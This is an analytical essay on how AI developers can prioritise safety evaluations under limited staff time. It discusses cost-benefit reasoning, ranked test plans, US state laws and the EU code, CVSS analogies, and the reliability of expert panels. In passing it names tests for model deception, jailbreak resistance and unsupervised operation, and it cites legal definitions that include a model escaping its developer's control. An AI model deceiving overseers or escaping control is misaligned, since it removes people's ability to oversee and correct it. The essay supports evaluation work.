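*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies the value of information to a company choosing which language models should handle which requests. Better information about quality was valuable only if it changed that choice. In the paper's example, better information raised spending on models from $3,109 to as much as $4,386 per million requests, because the company could put more of its budget into better models. A safety test can likewise be valuable even if it leads to more expensive safeguards.

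### Guessed probabilities, wider benefits and convenient answers

Nobody knows the exact chance that a new model is dangerous, but the team can use the calculation without it. In the example, the imperfect test has some value if that chance is between 3% and 53%, so experts who estimate it at 10%, 30% and 50% still agree that the result could matter. The team can also repeat the calculation with high and low estimates for the losses and the test's accuracy. If the test is worth its cost in only some cases, the report should give the range instead of a single value.

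Disagreement between experts can be a reason to test. Suppose one expert puts the chance of danger at 5% and another at 55%. By their estimates, the imperfect test is worth 1.3 to the first and nothing to the second. A team that finds both equally credible should use the average, 30%, which makes the test worth 7.8. If the organisers asked each expert only whether the test was worth running, they could drop a test that the team needs.

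Tests also inform the public, other companies and the developers of later models, and a calculation for one release leaves these benefits out. The team can include them by adding a term for each further decision that the result could change. Jackson and colleagues do something similar in health research, multiplying the value per person by the number of people a decision will affect. If test A is worth nothing for this release but 4 for each of three later models, its total value is 12. The team should name each decision and who would make it, since almost any test might be useful to someone eventually. Public accountability may justify a test even when no decision changes, and the team can list it as a separate benefit.

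The most worrying objection is that a developer could avoid an awkward test by declaring that the result wouldn't change anything. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do to meet regulatory standards. The developer's claim might even be true. If an unguarded release of a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 but the developer bears only 15 of it, paying 20 for safeguards never makes financial sense for the developer, even when the danger is certain. A perfect test is then worth nothing to the developer, although it would be worth 14 if the developer counted everyone's losses.

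The calculation therefore has to include harm to people outside the company, and someone independent should check the estimates. Before the test, the developer should also state in writing what it would do after each possible result. If it would add the safeguards whatever the result, that can justify skipping the test, as long as an outsider can confirm that the safeguards are in place and work. A plan to release the model whatever the result doesn't justify skipping the test, though the test is then useful only if someone else, such as a regulator, can act on the result.

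## Writing priorities into an evaluation plan or governance framework

A panel's scores, and any calculation of what each test is worth, must go into a document that people will follow under deadline pressure. It might be a plan for one release, a company policy or a law. Whoever writes it must decide which tests the team always runs, which it may drop, and who makes that choice.

### When a list should not have an order

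Some good checklists don't rank their items. Pilots complete every pre-flight check before they take off. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team covers in three short pauses. Confirming the patient's identity doesn't make up for failing to count the sponges, so the team gains nothing from knowing which of the two ranks higher. The same objection applies to ranking AI tests, because a model that passes seven tests can still cause a disaster through a danger that a skipped eighth test would have found.

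The objection is right that a good result on one danger doesn't cancel a bad result on another. But surgeons and pilots can use an unranked list because it is also short, each item takes seconds or minutes, the team has the means to do every item, and the whole list fits into the time available.

Checklists for reporting AI tests, such as the STREAM standard, often meet these conditions because most items take little time to write up. Lists of tests to run usually don't meet them, as in the invented example, where the eight tests take twice the staff-days the team has. Experts can also consider every item feasible even if a team can't complete the full list. Nearly all the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues judged every measure on a long list technically feasible, but that doesn't mean one company could carry out all of them at once.

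If missing any one of the eight dangers would be unacceptable, the company should hold the model back until the team has run all eight tests, and the panel should be able to recommend this. If the company instead gives the team an unranked list and half the staff-days it needs, somebody will still leave out half the work.

Ranking the items on a checklist can save time even when the team must complete all of them. Suppose a bad result on either of two required tests would stop the release and end the testing. Test A takes 40 days and has a 10% chance of a bad result, and test B takes 30 days and has a 15% chance. Running A first takes 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 67 days on average, and running B first takes 30 + 0.85 × 40 = 64 days. The team should start with the test that has the higher chance of stopping the release per day of work.

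### Minimum requirements and a ranked remainder

A plan can protect the items that nobody may trade away and still tell the team what to drop. It needs four parts:

- **Minimum requirements.** These are items the team must do whatever their rank, because law, policy or a safety argument doesn't allow anyone to trade them away.
- **A ranked remainder.** Every other item has a place in a single order.
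- **A stated depth for each item.** The plan specifies how thorough each test has to be.
- **A stopping rule.** The plan specifies what happens if time runs out.

In the example, skipping test A (biological-weapons assistance) left time for tests B, D, E and H. Now suppose company policy requires test A before every release. A takes 40 days, and the best use of the remaining 60 is B and D, which take 55, so the team has to drop E and H.

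| Place in the plan | Test | Staff-days | Running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | A. Biological-weapons assistance | 40 | 40 | Run in full |
| 1 | B. Cyberattack capability | 30 | 70 | Run in full |
| 2 | D. Deception | 25 | 95 | Run in full |
| 3 | E. Resistance to jailbreaks | 20 | 115 | Only with more days |
| 4 | H. Harmful advice to people in distress | 25 | 140 | Only with more days |
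| 5 | C. Operating without supervision | 30 | 170 | Only with more days |
| 6 | G. Discriminatory output | 15 | 185 | Only with more days |
| 7 | F. Privacy leaks | 15 | 200 | Only with more days |

E and H come next because another 40 days, added to the five left over, would cover both. C, G and F follow in order of the panel's points.

The team has to drop E and H because test A is required, and the plan should say so next to the requirement: "Policy requires test A. Without it, the team would also test resistance to jailbreaks and harmful advice." The policy may still be justified, because the result may be useful beyond this release and a fixed rule is harder to evade. But whoever maintains the policy needs to know which tests it displaces to judge whether it is worth keeping.

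Minimum requirements can inflate just as importance ratings do, because once people learn that the top tier is safe from cuts, every specialist has a reason to want their item in it. To limit this, the people writing the plan can insist on recording, for each requirement, the law, policy or argument behind it, the days it takes, and who may waive it. They can also cap the tier at a share of the budget, such as half. Test A fits under a cap of 50 days, but A and B together take 70. If the law requires more than the cap allows, the company has to add staff or time, because an internal cap can't override the law.

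Depth matters because "run test B" could mean an afternoon with an old question set or six weeks with outside specialists. The plan can define depth in terms an outsider could check, such as the number of attack attempts, the hours of specialist time, and whether the evaluators had a version of the model without its safeguards. Otherwise a team short of time can keep every test on the list by making each one too shallow to be of much use.

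Whoever writes the plan should set the stopping rule before testing starts, because after that people will know which results look awkward. Suppose A overruns and takes 55 days. B still fits, but only 15 days remain for D, which needs 25. One workable rule is to delay the release for any minimum requirement, and to take the days for an overrun from the lowest-ranked planned test. Here that test is D, so the person responsible for the release must either grant ten more days or sign a record that the team did not test for deception.

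### What laws and standards leave to the developer

Public rules on AI risk differ in how much of this structure they supply. NIST's *AI RMF* is a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks of all kinds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act.

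Three American states have laws for large developers, meaning those that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California has SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York has the RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois has SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

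| Document | Order of priority | Thresholds | Who decides what comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | A principle (highest risks first) but no fixed order | Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance | The organisation |
| European Commission code | Four compulsory risks of equal standing | The developer defines tiers for each risk | The code for those four risks, the developer for the rest |
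| California Legislature, SB 53 | Ten topics of equal standing | The developer defines them | The developer |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | The same ten topics, unranked | The developer defines them | The developer, though a state office can make further rules |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | The same ten topics, unranked | The developer defines them | The developer, with a yearly outside audit |

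NIST is the most direct about limited resources. It warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste them, and advises giving the highest risks "the most urgent prioritization" and the most thorough management. It also says its recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist", and lets organisations choose among them according to their capacity. However risks are ranked, NIST says that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it.

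NIST doesn't define how much risk is acceptable in its AI Risk Management Framework, so two companies could both follow the framework and drop different tests. It does ask organisations to document their risk tolerance and any risk that remains after they have acted, which gives outsiders something to check. A revised version is in progress, according to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

The EU code is closer to a set of minimum requirements. Every developer that signs it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each of these, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must also look for other risks to society as a whole, drawing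 on examples such as privacy, discrimination and public mental health. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

In the example, following the code could use up the whole budget. Tests A and B address weapons and cyberattacks, and C and D relate to loss of control. These four take 125 staff-days. The code also calls for developers to test their safeguards under attack when a release depends on them, which adds E and raises the total to 145. None of the eight tests is designed to cover large-scale manipulation.

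Under the European Commission text, a developer need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate, so last month's result for a nearly identical model might replace test A and reduce the total to 105 days. The effort should also be proportionate to the risk. But a team that still lacks time can't use that as a reason to release, because the code allows release only if the risk is acceptable. This gives the team a stopping rule, which a flat list does not, although the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable and must then justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office.

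The code also distinguishes light, often automated tests at chosen points during a model's life from full evaluations before release. For full evaluations, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Five people working for 20 days would supply the 100 staff-days in the example, although the code doesn't specify a number of staff.

The state laws require a developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. Tiered thresholds are optional. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could comply whether it put biological weapons first, put cyberattacks first, or treated them equally.

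The definition of catastrophic risk still implicitly prioritizes tests A to E, which all relate to it, over F, G and H, which mostly don't. In all three laws, it covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Harmful advice that injured hundreds of people in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would pass the limit.

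A developer short of time therefore has a legal reason to cut tests for privacy, discrimination and harmful advice first, however its panel ranks them. Other laws may cover those harms, but a plan should still record whether a test ranks low because the experts ranked it low or because this law doesn't cover it.

These laws can also make a developer's own order of priorities binding. Under the New York State Senate text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This gives developers an incentive to write vaguely, because it is much easier to see that a company has skipped the 30 staff-days of cyber testing it promised before every release than that it has failed to "prioritise severe risks".

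Writing the stopping rule into the framework may reduce that incentive. If the published rule is to drop the lowest-ranked test first when a required test overruns, a team that does so is following the framework. The rule shouldn't be so loose that it excuses any omission, and a company would need legal advice on its exact wording.

Illinois adds a check on how developers use this freedom by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the published framework. This is much easier when the framework states the order of the tests and the depth of each, because almost any choice would comply with a framework that only lists ten headings.

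### How two developers set priorities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sorts dangers into two groups. OpenAI monitors Tracked Categories against thresholds. Research Categories could also lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI is working on better ways to understand and test them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to SB 53 and the EU code, and confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

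According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a danger as risk-relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A high score on one criterion can't make up for failing another. This avoids a weakness of averaged ratings, which can rank a mild but likely harm above a severe one.

A severe danger can fail to qualify as a Tracked Category because nobody can measure it yet. The second group partly addresses this drawback by keeping such dangers on a list that still gets research money. Sorting dangers into two groups also doesn't rank them within a group, so a team that couldn't finish testing every Tracked Category would need another rule to decide which to test first.

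Anthropic's scaling policy has moved away from fixed requirements. Its first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own work, and risk reports with external review.

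Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals and reports whether the company met them. Goals it reported as complete in April 2026 include starting two ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. These goals let outsiders see where the company is putting some of its effort and whether it finished the work. But the company chooses the goals itself, and they don't rank tests by priority.

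GovAI approved of the change on balance, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. The same reasoning supports a ranked plan, which makes clear from the start that some tests may not happen. But admitting constraints can also become an easy way to lower a standard. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

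### What software security did about too many critical flaws

Security teams have faced a similar problem for years, with far more data. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". A common policy is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more, which resembles keeping every item that experts rate 7 to 9.

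FIRST, the international association that maintains CVSS, checked how well this works using 139,473 flaws and the attacks observed over 30 days in October 2023. It compared the severity rule with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it catches | Share of selected flaws that attackers exploited |
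|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS chance of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The severity rule selected more than half of all the flaws, and attackers exploited only about one in 25 of those. The prediction rule reduced the work by about 95% but missed more of the flaws that attackers exploited. Which rule is better depends on how many flaws a team can fix and how much harm a missed one would do. A flaw can be severe even if nobody has attacked it, so the severity scores weren't wrong, but they weren't enough to decide what to fix first.

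In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, started a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It directed federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a deadline, by default two weeks for newer flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. At the end of 2025 the catalogue held roughly 1,500 flaws, while researchers and companies had published more than 48,000 new flaws in that year alone. In effect, the catalogue is a tier of minimum requirements, and CISA adds flaws to it based on evidence of attacks, regardless of how severe experts think they are.

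That method transfers only partly to AI. Incidents can justify giving a test higher priority, and the EU code directs developers to consider serious incidents and near misses. But a catalogue of past attacks can't include disasters that haven't happened yet, and several of the dangers on AI lists would be unacceptable even once.

Decision trees transfer better because they give the analyst an instruction instead of a score that somebody still has to interpret. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and CISA adapted, an analyst assesses whether attackers are already using a software flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the organisation's work and the public would suffer. In CISA's version, the answers lead to one of four actions, ranging from "Track" (fix the flaw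 in the normal update cycle) to "Act" (involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible).

A similar tree for AI tests could have three questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a law, policy or safety argument require this test? | Run it in full | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Could any result change a decision? | Go to question 3 | Don't run it, and record why |
| 3. Has the model, its tools or its users changed enough that the last result may no longer hold? | Run it in full, in rank order | Run a short screening test |

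If policy requires Test A, the team stops at the first question. For Test B, the team reaches the third question and runs the test in full if the model has just gained access to hacking tools. An expert who disagrees with the outcome can point to the answer that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a rating of 8.

A decision tree can also produce inflated priorities, because it doesn't limit how many tests end in "run it in full", and people who want a particular test can slant their answers to get it. The team still needs the ranked order and the stopping rule for tests that reach the same instruction.

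### Keeping the order from becoming an excuse

A team can use a published ranking to justify skipping the tests at the bottom. In the plan above, tests F and G come last. If every release has 100 staff-days and the ranking never changes, the team will never test for privacy leaks or discriminatory output, even though the panel considered both tests critical. The panel ranked the tests for one release and may not have intended to exclude any of them permanently.

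Setting a maximum age for each result prevents this. For example, the team could run A and B at every release, which takes 70 days, and use the other 30 days to run one of C, D, E, H, or the pair F and G, rotating at each release. Every test would then run at least once in five releases. However, D, second in the ranked remainder, would miss four releases out of five. A team that finds this unacceptable can keep D in every plan and ask for extra days when another result becomes too old.

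Publishing the order also shows outsiders which dangers get less attention. Attackers might use this, and a developer might tune its model to the top few tests. This is a reason to keep some details confidential, but not to hide the whole order. The three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect security and trade secrets, if they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees. A company could similarly publish its tiers and give exact methods only to auditors.

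An unranked list carries the opposite risk, because each organisation can choose which items to test without disclosing its choice. Two companies could run entirely different tests and both truthfully say they used the same expert-approved list. Outsiders would not know unless the companies published what they left out.

A short record for each omission deals with both problems. For test E it might look like this:

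| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test not run | E. Resistance to jailbreaks |
| Reason | Required test A took 40 of the 100 staff-days, and B and D ranked higher |
| Evidence in its place | Result for the previous model, three months old |
| Remaining risk | New ways around the safeguards since that test |
| Approved by | Named person responsible for the release |
| Review | At the next release, in three months, or after a serious jailbreak, whichever comes first |

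The entry has to explain why the team kept other tests over this one. "Not enough time" isn't sufficient on its own, because it applies equally to every test the team dropped. Someone other than the approver should also read the entry, since a manager under pressure to release can sign a stack of these records without much thought.

Current rules already require some of this. Developers that sign the EU code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is failing. The review covers any cases where they did not follow the framework, and why. They must give each update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Before release, they must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. Those conditions are good triggers for bringing back a test that the team left out.

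In all three states, developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that moved an inconvenient test down its published order would have to justify the move publicly, as long as the order was specific enough for the move to count as one. The records are also useful inside the company. If test E is omitted from four releases in a row for the same stated reason, the team needs to either get a larger budget or admit that it doesn't intend to run the test.

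## Checking that the priorities hold up

A team that uses a ranking in its plan will skip some tests because of it. Before relying on the ranking, the team should check whether other experts, or the same experts on another day, would have produced the same one. It should also look for evidence that the ranking is right, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

### Redrawing the panel

The team can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the order would vary between panels, since convening hundreds of them isn't feasible. A computer draws ten experts at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some experts appear more than once and others not at all. It then recounts the votes using the experts drawn, and repeats the whole process thousands of times.

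When the ten experts in the invented example chose three tests each, A got eight votes, B seven, D five, and C and E three each. Suppose three experts chose ABD, two chose ABC, and the other five chose ABE, ADE, AFH, BDH and CEG. Redrawing this panel gives these results:

| Pair | First test ahead | Tied | Second test ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| A and D | 89% | 7% | 4% |
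| B and D | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| D and C | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| D and E | 74% | 11% | 15% |

The panel can't settle whether A should rank above B. Seven of the ten experts chose both tests or neither, two chose A without B, and one chose B without A. Support for D over C is only slightly stronger, since D fails to finish ahead in nearly three out of ten redraws. If opinion stayed split in the same proportions, A's lead over B would reach twice its standard error with about 116 experts, and D's lead over C would do so with about 76.

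The organisers can turn these comparisons into ranges of rank. They might count one test as reliably beating another if it leads in at least 85% of redraws. A test's best rank is then one more than the number of tests that reliably beat it, and its worst rank is eight minus the number it reliably beats. Under this rule, A ranks 1 to 2, B ranks 1 to 3, D ranks 2 to 5, and C and E each rank 3 to 7. The cutoff is a judgement, and raising it to 90% would widen D's range to 1 to 6. Reporting D's rank as "2 to 5" instead of "3" lets the team see that third place is not settled.

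Redrawing only reshuffles the people who answered. If the panel has no biologist, none of the redraws will have one either.

### Asking again, by group and by another method

A retest shows whether experts give the same answers a second time. The organisers can repeat a few of the closest comparisons two or three weeks later, without showing anyone the first results. Experts may remember their answers if they are asked sooner, and news about AI may change their views if the wait is much longer.

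The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters every month, has repeated a question after a long gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers 264 participants gave nine months apart. They estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 compares with the rise of humans. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. But 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by as much, so the steady average hid a good deal of individual change. The results don't show which of these people had learned something and which had answered carelessly.

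Results by subgroup show whether the whole panel shares the same order of priorities. Suppose the six experts who chose both A and B are security researchers. Six of A's eight votes and six of B's seven then come from one field. Among the other four experts, A, D, E and H tie with two votes each, so that group has no clear order. If the organisers give the two groups equal weight, A, B and D remain the top three, although E overtakes C. The plan therefore doesn't need to change, but readers should know that one group supplied most of the support for B.

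Organisers should name the subgroups before they see the results, because eight tests form 28 pairs, and anyone who compares enough small groups will find a pair whose order is reversed by chance. Subgroups sometimes differ little. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

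The last check is to ask the same experts about the same items using a different method, for example best-worst sets after a choose-three question. In the Quebec trial, raters and rankers agreed on the top six items but shared only one of their top three. A team that gets this result can rely on the group of six but should treat the order within it as unsettled. Both methods can still be wrong in the same way, because an item that the drafter worded badly or split into three will distort the results of both.

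### How accurate experts have been

All these checks measure whether the order would come out the same again (reliability), not whether it is right (validity). Ten experts who have all read the same mistaken report could give the same wrong order every time. Nobody can observe the true importance of a test, but experts also make forecasts about AI that can be checked against what happens.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

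| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to use a panel instead of one adviser.

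Newer forecasts have mostly been too slow as well. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

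One surprise doesn't discredit a 10% forecast, but most groups of forecasters have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that the public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

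The record on risks is more mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. However, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would succeed at all three. Only 5% did, no better than the 7% of those with only the internet.

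The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small, but the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of bootstrap resamples. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer models.

These experts underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help people do lab work. A panel ranking AI tests could make the same mistakes, placing a test too low because it thinks the ability is years away, or too high because it assumes a good score means real harm will follow. Asking about the ability and the harm separately makes either mistake easier to find.

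The tournament offers little support for giving more weight to experts who forecast well, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. According to Longterm Wiki, the median domain expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030, but the answers won't settle which group is right about the risk by 2100.

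### Back-testing against incidents

A back-test compares the panel's ranking with events that happened after the panel answered. A team could take publicly reported AI incidents from 2025 and 2026, have two people independently match each one to a checklist item, and look up where the panel ranked that item. The two people shouldn't know the ranks, or they may choose matches that make the ranking look better. If the panel met in early 2026, only later incidents are a fair test, because the experts had already heard about the earlier ones.

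Even a rough check is informative. Saeri and colleagues name privacy violations, discriminatory output and fraud using faked voices or video as AI harms that already affect people daily. In the invented example, tests F and G cover privacy violations and discriminatory output, but they come last in the plan. None of the eight tests covers this kind of fraud.

The missing item is the more useful finding, since a recurring type of incident that matches nothing on the list is a strong case for adding an item. The low ranks of F and G are harder to interpret, because the panel may have judged that rarer dangers would do more harm. Similarly, finding no incidents under test A wouldn't show that the panel overrated biological weapons. One incident involving them could do more harm than thousands of smaller ones, and safeguards may be why there have been none.

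Incident reports also over-represent visible harms. A fake video is public, but someone who follows bad advice from a private conversation may never connect the harm with the AI system. Suppose half of all privacy leaks reach the news but only 5% of cases of harmful advice do. Ten reported leaks would then imply about 20 real ones, and four reported cases of harmful advice would imply about 80. Harmful advice would be four times as common as leaks despite having fewer reports. Deception by a model is even harder to count, because nobody reports it when it succeeds.

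A back-test is therefore better for finding gaps in the list than for correcting its order. It can support moving an item up when incidents have been more frequent or severe than the experts predicted, but only if the organisers recorded those predictions.

### Language models as panellists

Language models can rate a long list in minutes, which could save scarce expert time, but like people, they tend to rate nearly everything high. In one direct comparison, they were much less selective than the experts. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, asked three models whether studies of spine surgery should report each of 166 items. A Delphi panel of surgeons had already judged the same items and reached consensus on 98 of them. The models put between 81% and 96% of the items in the top two of five categories.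 All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons supported, while the opposite disagreement occurred only once. Two of the models gave the top mark to all 14 items about complications.

The models' ratings still followed the surgeons' order to some extent, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71. The question format accounted for part of the ceiling effect. When the researchers told the models to return a single digit and not to decline on a sample of 40 items, the share of ratings in the top two categories fell by 30 percentage points for one model and 15 for another, but hardly changed for the third. İyigün and colleagues call this format "forced choice", although each model still rated one item at a time and could give every item the top mark. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model had to choose three items out of eight.

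Khan and Prithula, in *PSI-Delphi*, propose using a panel made up only of models to set weights when no data exist. They had three models score how strongly regulators of AI in education should protect six things, such as students, data and institutions. The models then saw one another's scores and reasons and scored again. Students scored highest, at 10, and institutions lowest, at 5.67, so the models separated the items. But the scale ran only from 5 to 10, and no human panel scored the same list.

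Agreement between the models was nearly perfect, but this is weaker evidence than the same agreement between people would be, because models learn from much of the same text and can share its errors. The published scores are also inconsistent. One model wrote that it lowered its score for institutions "from 7", but the first-round table lists that score as 5, and four of the model's other scores have similar mismatches. First-round agreement may therefore have been lower than reported. Khan and Prithula present the method as a complement to human experts, suited to early scoping.

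*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a mixed panel that keeps people in charge of the judgement. One Gemini model gathers and summarises the evidence, a facilitator checks it, and about six senior experts rate the items and give reasons. When the researchers tested the model alone on six published consensus documents, it reproduced 95% of the conclusions. They restricted it to sources that predated each document, but its training data may have included the conclusions. It also lacked the experts' practical reasoning, such as recognising when a general rule doesn't apply. Reproducing what a panel agreed on is also easier than deciding which of the agreed items should come first.

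Models look more useful for estimating quantities. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave a model five expert personas and asked it to predict how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity tests, using the results of other agents. With the two strongest models, the average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points. Most of that skill depended on the agents' identities, and it disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests. On one of the three tests, the largest error was for an agent that beat every agent the panel had seen, which is often the situation when a team evaluates a new model.

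General forecasting results support this use. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares people and bots forecasting at the same time, and reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less standard questions, such as what would happen if some condition held, which is the form many questions about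 safeguards take.

An evaluation team can reasonably use models to find missing items, test the wording of questions and estimate likelihoods or staff-days. It should report the models' answers separately from the experts' votes. Five personas of one model shouldn't be counted as five experts, and using a model from the company whose product is being tested creates a conflict of interest.

### When to run a new round

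The software-task forecast that a new model nearly matched within weeks shows how quickly the assumptions behind an order can expire. A fixed yearly review could miss this, so the organisers should ask the panel what would change its order and write the answers down as triggers. A sensible set might be:

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| A model gains a tool or an ability that the experts assumed it lacked | Ask the panel again about the tests this affects and those ranked next to them |
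| A test result or forecast falls outside the range the experts gave | Re-estimate the likelihood of harm, then check the order |
| A serious incident matches no item | Add an item and have the panel compare it with the existing ones |
| A test's cost changes, or a law adds a requirement | Recalculate the plan from the existing answers |
| Six months pass without any of these | Repeat the comparisons closest to the cutoff |
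| Twelve months pass | Run a full round with some new experts |

The six- and twelve-month limits are judgement calls, and a company that releases a major model every few months may need shorter ones. Most triggers call for a few questions instead of a full survey, because experts who receive a long questionnaire every quarter will stop answering.

Between rounds, a team could use a panel of language models as an inexpensive way to check whether its priorities may need revisiting. Lorenz and Fritz reran a completed study on sea-level rise with observations published after it, and the new evidence refined the estimates. A team could similarly give the models news about AI each month and consult its human experts if the models' ranking changes. It should use the same version of each model every time, because a model update could also change the ranking.

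For the human rounds, the organisers should keep the wording of every unchanged item and invite some of the original experts back. If the returning experts have moved D above B, opinion has probably changed. If only the newcomers prefer D, the difference may come from who was asked.
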